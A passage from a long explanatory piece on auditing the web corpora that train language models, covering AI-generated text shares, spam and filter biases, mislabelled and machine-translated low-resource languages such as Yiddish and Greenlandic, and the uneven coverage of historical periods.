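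The share again depends on whether one counts pages or words. Long pages contained AI text about twice as often as short ones, so pages with AI text probably hold more than 24% of all words. Studies of narrower populations have also found higher figures. Visokay and colleagues cite Dolezal and colleagues, who found about 35% among newly archived English pages by mid-2025, and the company Graphite, which classed nearly half of English articles as primarily AI-generated.

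The estimate for other languages is the least secure. The Pangram detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark, so the estimate counts each page it flags as nearly three. That rate may not apply to the pages studied, because the benchmark's AI text came from 2023 models and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that appeared in none of the validation data. If false alarms are negligible and the detector catches half of such text, the 17.0% estimate falls to about 12%, well below the published interval of 15.4% to 18.4%. The gap with English is more secure, since it would disappear only if the detection rate were as low as about 19%. The English estimate depends mostly on one detector, because Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages by the study's fitted error rates.

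### Looking for problems that nobody has listed

Visokay and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but spam is harder to specify in advance because spammers keep changing their vocabulary and borrow innocent phrases. In Chinese, for example, "old driver" can mean someone who shares pornography. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, therefore trained a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, on a small sample of each corpus instead of using fixed word lists. Training repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, so a phrase that spammers use constantly becomes a single token. A language model then sorted the tokens into normal text, pornography, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous fragments, using web search results as context.

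A 0.25% sample estimated category shares with a relative error of about 4% when tested against a full count. Sampling was 148 times faster but missed 23% of the tokens. Across 11 open corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.5% in WuDao to 83.4% in OSCAR. In Chinese Common Crawl, it rose from 34.8% in the 2024 snapshot to 79.5% in the 2026 snapshot.

Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these percentages do not mean that four fifths of Chinese pages are spam. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so ordinary prose adds little to the total, while stock phrases from spam add a lot. The researchers' statement that 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot "is Adult Content" therefore goes too far. Some of the labels are also debatable, since the name of a popular video game counts as pollution. The method is better suited to comparing corpora,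 where the differences are large enough to hold despite these problems. A shared blocklist would be of limited use, because 96% of the 106,671 polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora.

Šuppa and colleagues asked an AI agent, a Claude model with tools for querying the Slovak corpus, to search for defects without naming any particular one. In each run the agent could read up to 300 documents, and it had to turn every suspicion into a rule that selects the affected documents. A native speaker then judged documents from each rule, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. Three runs costing under $3 each produced seven rules. For six of them, the speaker found defects in 53% to 100% of the documents, compared with 8% of the random ones. For the seventh rule, meant to catch a network of machine-translated sites, the speaker found defects in 7%.

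The content farm, the largest find, had passed FineWeb2's filters and at its peak supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl. The speaker judged 74% of a sample from it defective, so about 4% is a better estimate of the defective share of the corpus than 5.3%. The sample had only 19 documents, so the margin of error is wide.

The speaker's judgements measure how often a rule picks bad documents, but not what share of the bad documents it catches, so how much the agent missed is unknown. Only the content-farm rule came up in more than one run, although all three runs found some form of adult spam. The researchers also tried a simpler method, showing the same model 300 documents with low language-detection scores. The model produced more rules that held up than in any agent run, at less than half the cost. However, the agent also measured how many documents each defect affected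 and explained why the filters had missed them. Running its rules on all 26.5 million documents now takes less than a second, which makes it practical to repeat the audit on later crawls.

### What auditors cannot observe

Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training corpora. An outsider can audit Common Crawl but has to guess at the filtering, the licensed data and the final mix. Those can make the training corpus very different from Common Crawl. Reflection AI's published mix had seven times as many tokens of English web text as of web text in all other languages combined, even though about 59% of the pages in Common Crawl are mainly in other languages.

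Who wrote the text is also usually unclear, because few pages state the writer's age, sex, income or schooling, and a label based on the web address doesn't provide them. The AboutMe dataset uses descriptions that people post on their own websites, so it covers only people who have a website and choose to describe themselves.

Visokay and colleagues note that Common Crawl lacks anything behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks crawlers, which excludes many major social media platforms. They also set a minimum length that excludes standalone posts, comments and reviews, so their 24% figure does not apply to short remarks.

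An outside estimate can give a rough idea of the size of such a gap. If OBDILCI is right that 19% of web pages are in Chinese, then Common Crawl's Chinese share, at 5%, is about a quarter of what it should be. But this comparison doesn't show whether the missing pages describe the same mix of events and opinions as the ones the crawler found.

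## Measuring what corpus filters remove

Auditors can examine the pages that a filter discarded, though seldom those that a crawler missed. Anyone can run a published filter on raw Common Crawl pages and compare the input with the output. If the auditor knows who wrote the pages, or whom they mention, the removal rate for each group shows how the filter changed the mix. For example, a filter that removes 47% of pages on one topic and 19% on another keeps 53% and 81% of them, which multiplies the ratio of second-topic pages to first-topic pages by 0.81/0.53, or about 1.5. This factor becomes part of the ratio of report rates.

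### How the main filters work

A word blocklist removes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. Rule-based filters set limits on length, repetition and symbols, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline. One popular set of rules, from DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, also requires text to contain a few common English words such as "the" and "with". Language identifiers score how likely a page is to be in English, and developers choose the cutoff.

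The effects of quality classifiers are harder to predict. Like the one used for Olmo 3, they usually learn to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and the developer favours the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that an ideal classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p<sub>ref</sub>(x) / (p<sub>ref</sub>(x) + p<sub>web</sub>(x)),

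where the two probabilities are those of finding such a page in the reference collection and on the web. If two pages are equally typical of Wikipedia, the one that is more typical of the ordinary web gets the lower score.

Some newer classifiers use a large language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. The large model rates a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a small model learns to reproduce the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much these scores depend on style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from one widely used classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of documents rose from a score of two or lower to at least three, the usual threshold.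 The rewriting may also have tidied the content, but plainly written pages probably do lose points for their style.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

Few pages identify their authors, so *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses the descriptions that people and organisations post about themselves. From 24 Common Crawl snapshots, the researchers collected 10.3 million English-language sites with a page whose address contained a term such as "about-me" or "bio". They used that page to learn about the site's creator and tested the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site.

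They grouped the sites into 50 topics by vocabulary and separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. They trained a model on hand-labelled sentences to pick out the roles people claimed for themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". To locate the sites, they used geoparsing software, which finds place names in a text and uses the context to decide which place each one means, so that "Alexandria, Virginia" is not mistaken for the city in Egypt. This gave a country for 63% of sites, whereas domain endings such as .uk would have covered only 10%. They checked 200 pages by hand and estimated that 91% of the country labels were correct.

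The ten filters were the Gopher rules, five quality scores based on Wikipedia and similar references, and four language identifiers. The Gopher rules have fixed cutoffs. For the other nine filters, Lucy and colleagues examined which pages a developer would lose by removing roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, and which would remain after keeping only the top tenth.

The Gopher rules removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from women's fashion sites. Among roles, the rates ranged from 16% for counsellors to 42% for jewellery designers. Rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many pages in the heavily filtered topics were product lists or had probably consisted mostly of pictures.

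The quality classifiers also sorted pages largely by topic, and which topics scored highest depended on the reference collection. A classifier trained to recognise pages that Reddit users had linked to put 32% of news and media pages in its top tenth. One trained on Wikipedia favoured university, film and music pages. Another, trained on Wikipedia, Reddit links and books, put a third of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

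Location had a larger effect on the language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though another identifier had already classed all the pages as probably English. Some pages contained names of products, people or places that the software mistook for another language, and others were bilingual. Eastern Asian sites also often sold equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere. But Asian sites still scored lowest on all four identifiers after the researchers adjusted for topic and page length.

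Filters differ widely in how much they remove from blogs, which are a source of evidence about everyday life. Blogs were among the topics that the Gopher rules removed least, and one language identifier placed 22% of blog pages in its top tenth, but three of the quality classifiers placed 16% to 21% of them in the bottom tenth. A developer who uses all three kinds of filter could therefore lose many blogs to the quality classifier. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so their rates do not measure the combined effect of a real pipeline. Their initial selection of English pages may also have excluded some of the writers whose pages language identifiers score lowest.

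### Which writing scores as high quality

Websites differ in their purpose as well as in who writes them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by studying a single genre, US high school newspapers. They rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality.

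Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food and restaurants, after adjustment for length and pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9 points.

Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with one extra point, and the gap between an entirely urban county and an entirely rural one was about 7 points. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

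High scores also did not indicate accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those rated unreliable. In essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays on advertising scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that invites personal experience.

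### Text by a group and text about it

The AboutMe and school newspaper studies measure how much text by a group is lost, which can differ greatly from the loss of text about it. An encyclopaedia article on home inspection could pass a filter that drops home inspectors' own websites. A blocklist could remove a news report about a transgender politician, whoever wrote it, but keep a transgender author's gardening blog. Losing text about a group affects what a model associates with the group. When a filter removes the members' own writing, the model has to rely on other people's descriptions to imitate them.

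In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl samples and counted how many mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, each one removed. A blocklist of mainly sexual words, which the makers of C4 had used, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. Among all the people in the samples, women's share of mentions would fall from 21.5% to 21.2% with the blocklist and rise to 24.7% with the classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn mainly about filters for harmful content that remove mentions of women more often, but the quality classifier changed women's share about ten times as much as the blocklist did, in the opposite direction.

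Dialect studies fall between the two, because they measure text that resembles a group's writing. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. By their counts, the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use.

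The labels were inaccurate, though. Annotators who speak the variety found its features in only 45% of the C4 documents that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts that had these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Deas and colleagues also found that 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove text labelled as African American Language than text labelled as White Mainstream English. That test used web documents with probabilities of at least 0.8, the range where the labels were least accurate in C4. The blocklist removed documents labelled as African American Language at a high rate, but many of them may not have been ordinary writing by African Americans.

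### An audit of sentences about gender and origin

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents. Two were word lists, Shutterstock (the same list of sexual words) and HateBase (a list of slurs). The other two were the toxicity classifier used to build Dolma, an open corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences each filter flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mention.

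| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems they tested flag marginalised groups too often. For mentions of transgender people, only one of the four filters fits that conclusion. The Shutterstock list flagged those mentions 1.6 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, but HateBase and the Dolma classifier flagged them slightly less often.

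The denominator is a bigger problem. According to the paper's methods section, these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they would not show what share of all sentences about transgender people the blocklist removes. They could also differ between groups that the blocklist treats identically. Suppose it flags 20 in every thousand sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 20 about the first group and 5 about the second. The blocklist's share of flagged sentences would be 50% for the first group and 80% for the second. The published figures also do not match the methods section's description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77%.

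The figure for Central America needs a separate check. One blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about the region and the other flagged 0.2%, which could easily happen if most of the sentences came from a few near-identical adult advertisements. The confidence intervals would not reveal this, because the method used to calculate them treats every sentence as independent. Counting the distinct websites and the matched words would show whether the result reflects text about Central America more broadly or only a few repeated advertisements.

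Two linguistics undergraduates also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Blocklists ignore context, so they plausibly catch a lot of harmless text, but the percentage is only a rough guide because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46). They also had to decide whether to remove a document after reading one sentence of it.

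### What filtering does to the finished model

Developers filter because it makes models more capable. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. With most reference collections, stricter filtering raised scores on a test of school science questions. The strictest selections often made the models worse at predicting the reference collection itself, so the benefit came more from discarding bad pages than from imitating the good ones. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports similar gains for Google's Gemma 3 models of various sizes. Training on 172 billion filtered tokens gave significantly better results on eight common tasks than training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

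Those benchmarks would not show whether a model had become worse at representing some people. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested for this directly in *No Filter*, though with models that match images to captions. They trained three models on pairs with English captions only, and three on a worldwide collection whose captions were machine-translated into English. Each model was trained on ten billion pairs. Because of the translation, the two datasets differed mainly in content rather than language.

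The English-only filter raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures, from 68.2% to 70.4%. But it lowered accuracy on landmarks around the world from 49.5% to 43.8%. On photographs of household objects, it widened the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes from 27.4 to 32.5 percentage points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have kept the filter. Training on the worldwide data first, then briefly on English data, avoided most of this trade-off.

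There is less evidence from text models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that fine-tuning reduces but does not eliminate the effects of content filters on a model's behaviour. For example, developers may have to choose between a model that recognises toxic text well and one that produces less of it. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that a one-billion-parameter model was worse at predicting terms whose examples had low quality scores, but found no significant link with toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, and informal text may be harder to predict even when no filter has removed it.

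Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains matched text models with and without a filter and compares whose opinions they express. Cost is one likely reason, since Frauen and colleagues note that retraining a model for every candidate mix of data is often infeasible. Models as small as those of Nait Saada and colleagues would be affordable to train but may be too weak to give meaningful answers to survey questions.

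## Checking languages with little text

An audit of a corpus's English text reveals little about its Yiddish or Swahili, because the same software makes different mistakes in each language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the construction of the multilingual corpus that supplied the Slovak text discussed earlier. Models trained on Arabic or Russian did best when the developers kept only pages that the language detector scored above 0.8. For Swahili the best cutoff was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages. A single cutoff for every language would have discarded usable Swahili or let in junk in other languages.

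The developers also needed a list of each language's most common words so that they could apply the Gopher rule about common words to languages other than English. But some source texts, particularly small Wikipedias, contained so much English that English words got onto the lists.

A low-resource language, meaning one with little usable digital text whatever its number of speakers, therefore needs an audit of its own:

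1. Verify the language label with a second detector, or with a list of words that only this language uses.
2. Count the domains that the documents come from and note how much the largest ones supply.
3. Look for the same pages in many other languages.
4. Have fluent speakers read a random sample and judge whether each document is in the right language, whether a machine translated it, and who seems to have written it for whom.

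The sample can be small. If speakers find 30 defective documents in a random 100, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to decide whether to trust the corpus.

Using a model instead of native speakers to check text is risky. Burkert and colleagues asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical, and 29 of the models did no better than chance. The models missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. Linguists had picked these sentences because they were hard for models, and the same models did far better on ordinary errors. A model might therefore catch obvious nonsense but accept a fluent page that a native speaker would find odd.

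### Wrong labels

Even a very accurate language detector can fill a small language's corpus with text in another language. Suppose a crawl holds 100 million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a small relative of it. If the detector mislabels one in 10,000 pages of the large language as the small one, it adds 10,000 wrong pages to the 1,000 real ones, and only about 9% of the resulting corpus is in the small language. A test set with equal numbers of pages in each language would hardly reveal the problem.

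Penedo and colleagues report that pages in a larger related language, mislabeled as the smaller one, sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's data. To find these pages, they listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then counted the documents that contained none of the listed words. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none. They removed those documents from the data for these languages, except where the web address pointed to the right language.

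Some false labels probably remain. FineWeb2 has 3.4 gigabytes of text labelled Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500, and only 3.1 gigabytes labelled Swahili. The documents labelled Middle High German contain half a billion words and average about 6,000 words each, so many of them may be scans of later German books. The corpus also has more than three times as many documents labelled Bosnian as Croatian, although Croatian has more speakers. The two languages are so similar that an auditor comparing Bosnia with Croatia shouldn't rely on these labels.

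### Corpora made of scripture

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half the documents come from Bible-related sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. The Bible accounts for most of this.

The figure counts languages rather than speakers, and many of the corpora are tiny. Only 203 of the combinations have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. The figure is also approximate, because Penedo and colleagues classified whole domains. Their list of Bible sites includes jw.org, where Jehovah's Witnesses also publish magazines. But they labelled only the most common domains, so a small church's own website would not count as religious.

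Missionary organisations publish in many languages in which hardly anyone else publishes online, but Penedo and colleagues also point to the language detector, which was trained on Bible translations for many small languages because they were often the only clean text available. It may therefore recognise religious text more reliably than everyday writing. If so, a page's content affects whether it enters the corpus, and the corpus alone cannot show how much of the language's online writing is religious.

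A predictor trained mainly on scripture would learn a formal, often old-fashioned register of the language, with little of the slang or half-finished sentences that people use with friends. Its training text would mention kings, flocks and sacrifices often, and phones or school fees almost never. The text would also present Christian beliefs as true, even if most speakers of the language are Muslim. If someone asked in that language what a family does when a child falls ill, the predictor would have more descriptions of miraculous healing to draw on than of clinic visits.

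A corpus of Bible translations may describe translators and missionaries better than speakers. People in the ancient Near East wrote the original, a religious organisation decided to publish it, and a translator, sometimes a foreigner, chose the words. Some missionaries also shaped the written language. Samuel Kleinschmidt, born in Greenland to a missionary couple, devised the spelling that Greenlandic used until 1973 and translated parts of the Bible. A Bible translation is still good evidence about a language's grammar and much of its vocabulary, but very weak evidence about what its speakers think or do.

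A simple check is to remove the religious and Wikipedia domains and count the documents that remain. If there are only a few dozen, most of what a model appears to know about the speakers must come from text in other languages.

### The same page in many languages

A commercial page that exists in 25 languages is probably machine-translated, because few publishers would pay for that many human translations. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, applied this idea to Common Crawl pages from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots began adding text. They took sentence pairs that earlier researchers had matched by meaning and joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if "hello" is paired with "hola" and also with "olá", the three form a group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

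An automatic measure of translation quality averaged 74.5 for sentences that appeared in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Quality also dropped among sentences of similar length, and Thompson and colleagues took this as strong evidence that machines had produced most of the translations that appeared in many languages.

Of all the sentences in the collection, 57.1% belonged to groups with three or more languages. That figure excludes untranslated sentences, and only 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. But sentences in the ten languages with the least text belonged to groups averaging 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues infer that a large part of the web in the smaller languages that translation software supports is machine translated. Their evidence for the very smallest languages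 is indirect, because they had no total sentence counts for 36 of the 90 languages. Crawlers may also exaggerate the problem by following links from a page to its translations.

Content translated in bulk differs from typical web content. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences from the collection by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences with a translation in one other language and 40.1% of those in groups of eight or more languages. Business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%. The heavily translated English sentences were also shorter, averaging 60 characters instead of 104.

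Thompson and colleagues searched online for 100 of the heavily translated opinion sentences and found that most came from articles that took little expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or being taken more seriously at work. The articles seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn advertising money. A predictor that learns a small language from the translations will learn this advice as if the language's speakers had written it.

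A text can exist in many languages without having been machine translated. Human translators have put the Bible into many languages, and governments and international bodies also pay for human translations. In Thompson and colleagues' sample, the share of religious sentences rose from 3.4% to 5.4% as the number of language versions increased. An auditor therefore has to check which sites the repeated pages come from and have speakers of the language read some of them.

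### An audit of Yiddish

Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, carried out these checks on the 143,708 pages, from 7,621 domains, in the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl. Yiddish has roughly a million speakers and shares a script with Hebrew, which confuses general-purpose detectors, so they trained a classifier to tell the two languages apart from short sequences of letters. On 50,030 pages whose web addresses indicated a language, the classifier agreed with the address 99.6% of the time.

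To find machine translation, they looked for web addresses with a Yiddish language code, such as a subdomain beginning with "yi". But the Yiddish edition of the *Forward*, a newspaper with native writers, has a similar address. So they also counted the other language editions of 50 suspected translation sites and 50 native sites. The suspected sites averaged 25 and the native sites fewer than one. They also inspected several hundred domains by hand. Many of the suspected sites offered gambling or pornography. Today's native speakers are mostly Hasidic or otherwise strictly Orthodox, and are very unlikely to publish such material openly.

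| Pages in the Yiddish part of mC4 | Share |
|---|---|
| Known native Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Apparently machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 21.9% |
| Short fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 6.2% |

The shares for native and machine-translated text are minimums, since some of the unclassified pages belong to each. Vocabulary provides a further check. Yiddish has many everyday words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, and these made up 10.2% of content words on native pages but 3.6% on the suspected translations.

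Katz and colleagues built a cleaner corpus of 915 million words, but it is selective in a different way, with far more text from twentieth-century books than from today's speakers. About 79% of the words come from scanned books, most of them from the past hundred years. The researchers included two discussion forums because they knew of no other large public source of informal Yiddish written today.

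### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia can be an unreliable sample of a language, though developers often treat it as reliable. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, summarising the findings, says they had used translation software that produced grammatical errors, invented words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to outsiders.

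Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, had decided to close the site about two weeks before the article appeared. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted the proposal on 12 September, citing the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Any content worth keeping was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia develops new language editions.

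The closure does not remove the pages from corpora that already contain them. FineWeb2's crawls end in April 2024, so it could include output from early experimental translators, but not pages people made after Google Translate added Greenlandic that June.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia is one of several with this problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also estimated that more than two thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, contained some machine-translated text. These estimates are rough. Penedo and colleagues set several of their filter cutoffs using each language's Wikipedia, where one existed, so a poor edition could distort the standard for every other page in that language.

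Machine translation does less damage where fluent editors correct it, so the number of active editors who speak the language may be a better guide to a Wikipedia edition's quality than the number of articles. Anyone using that measure could have identified the Greenlandic edition as unreliable years earlier.

### What happens in the models

Models handle languages better when the web has more text in them. Burkert and colleagues had each of their 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three of the smaller models also scored how much of the meaning survived, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 300 translations, the three models' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of professional annotators.

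Across the 29 languages, the correlation between the average score and the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.94. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Between these two languages, the score rises by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in web share. Similarity to English does not seem to explain the pattern, because the correlation was still 0.84 after the researchers removed all Indo-European languages.

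Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest web shares of the 29 languages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that official status in the European Union helped, since it brings institutional investment and carefully translated documents. The gap between languages is also narrowing in newer models. Across models released between May 2024 and June 2026, the average for the ten languages with the weakest digital presence rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-supported languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Testing the current model is therefore better than relying on results for an older one.

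The correlation doesn't show that the web text in each language is sound, because errors on the scale of those in the Yiddish corpus could be common without weakening it much. If 58% of a language's pages were false or machine-translated, the amount of good text would fall by a factor of about 2.4, while web shares in the study vary by a factor of more than 100,000.

The Yiddish study shows more specifically what a model may learn from poor text. Katz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish and compared the results with versions by native writers. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of content words in the native versions but only 1.6% in Llama's. Llama often replaced them with Germanic words, and the Hebrew or Aramaic words it did use were mostly names and religious terms such as "Torah". A standard automatic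 score for translation quality barely reflected the loss.

Llama's Yiddish thus has the same deficiency as the machine-translated pages. Katz and colleagues note that its 1.6% is even lower than the 3.6% on those pages, but the two figures come from different kinds of text. Compared with native writing of the same kind, Llama used such words about a quarter as often, and the translated pages about a third as often. Further training on the cleaner corpus raised the model's rate to 4.7%. The new text was also far more plentiful, so the experiment does not show how much of the original problem came from machine translation. Llama may also have filled gaps in its Yiddish with patterns learned from German.

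### Values carried over from English

A model can translate a language well and still misrepresent the people who speak it. The Coalition on Digital Impact, which works on multilingual AI, makes this distinction in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026), where it introduces a guide for communities to assess how AI represents their language. Burkert and colleagues' test cannot detect such misrepresentation because it starts from English sentences and checks only whether their meaning is preserved.

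Values from English text could reach a model's Fijian answers in several ways. The Fijian text may be translated from English articles. The model may have so little Fijian text on a subject that it relies on what it learned in English. Post-training, if it was mostly in English, may also have given the model opinions that it expresses in every language. The Yiddish results make such transfer plausible, but they measured vocabulary rather than values.

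A direct test needs a survey of the speakers. Suppose 80% of them say that grown children should live near their parents, compared with 30% of Americans. A researcher could put the same question to the model under three conditions:

- in English, about an American
- in the small language, about a member of the community
- in English, about the same member of the community

If the model gives "yes" probabilities of 35%, 40% and 70%, its answer in the small language is much closer to American opinion than to the speakers' own. The 70% would show that the model has better information about the community than it uses when it answers in that language, so a user would do better to ask in English and describe the person.

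A mistranslated question could produce the same pattern, so speakers of the language should check the wording. The test should also include factual questions with known answers in the same format, because a model that barely understands the language may give probabilities near 50% for everything. Repeating the test on the base model would help show whether the opinions came from the corpus or from post-training. For many small languages no suitable survey exists, so researchers would have to conduct one before they could tell whether a model's answers resemble the speakers' views.

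## Checking how well each historical period is covered

Researchers cannot survey the people of 1850 as they can the living speakers of a small language. A text predictor can describe the people of 1850 only from surviving documents, many of which were written much later.

### Three dates

A historical text can have three dates: when the event happened, when someone wrote about it, and when someone digitised the text. Suppose a ship sank in 1850, a passenger described the sinking in a memoir in 1890, and a library scanned the memoir in 2007. An auditor who files the memoir under 1850 will mistake the language and opinions of 1890 for those of 1850. The scanning date matters too, because scanning adds modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

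A predictor prompted about 1850 may draw mainly on later writing. People writing in 1850 had little reason to state the year, so a prompt that begins "In 1850, most families" looks more like a history book than a letter from that year, and a predictor should continue it as a later author would. Web corpora may also contain little text from the period. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of two trillion tokens, about 886 billion of them from public-domain books and periodicals. Less than 2% of the pages from the top thousand domains in FineWeb, a web corpus, overlapped with the collection.

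*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found no evidence that asking a model to play a historical character produced convincing results with the leading models at the time of the study. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers that nobody in 1914 would have written, such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914". A prompt can specify the date of writing more reliably if developers labelled the training text with dates.

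Whether later writing is a problem depends on the question. A modern demographer who has counted burials is probably a better source on the death rate in 1850 than a newspaper of the time, but the newspaper is a better source on what people thought of railways.

### How text is spread over time

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) counted volumes by decade in the collection that Harvard Library and Google began scanning in 2006. The collection lists about 1.08 million volumes, and 60% of them date from 1820 to 1920.

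| Decade | Volumes |
|---|---|
| 1750s | 1,215 |
| 1850s | 48,188 |
| 1900s | 131,338 |
| 1910s | 66,737 |
| 1930s | 4,960 |
| 1990s | 2,493 |

The collection has about 26 times as many volumes from the 1900s as from the 1930s, enough to hide a large change in what people wrote about. Suppose unemployment is a main subject of 2% of books from the 1900s and 20% of books from the 1930s. The collection would then hold about 2,630 such books from the 1900s and 990 from the 1930s. A model trained on it would be trained on more books about unemployment from before the First World War than from the Depression, although authors in the 1930s were ten times as likely to write about it. Dividing each count by the number of volumes from that decade corrects the comparison, provided the library collected and scanned books on the subject equally thoroughly for both decades.

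Copyright probably explains much of the fall. Works published in the United States by the end of 1930 are now in the public domain, but most later books are harder to release. But the number of volumes had already halved in the 1910s, and American books from that decade were out of copyright when scanning began, so something else must have contributed.

The table counts volumes rather than tokens and covers many languages. It also leaves out the 32% of volumes without a usable date, including periodicals, whose catalogue dates tend to describe the life of the whole series. Even so, a developer who combined this collection with web text would get a lot of writing from around 1900 and from recent decades, with a gap between them. Newspapers or licensed books might fill the gap. Otherwise, most of what the model learned about the 1950s would come from people writing decades later.

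### What was lost before anyone could scan it

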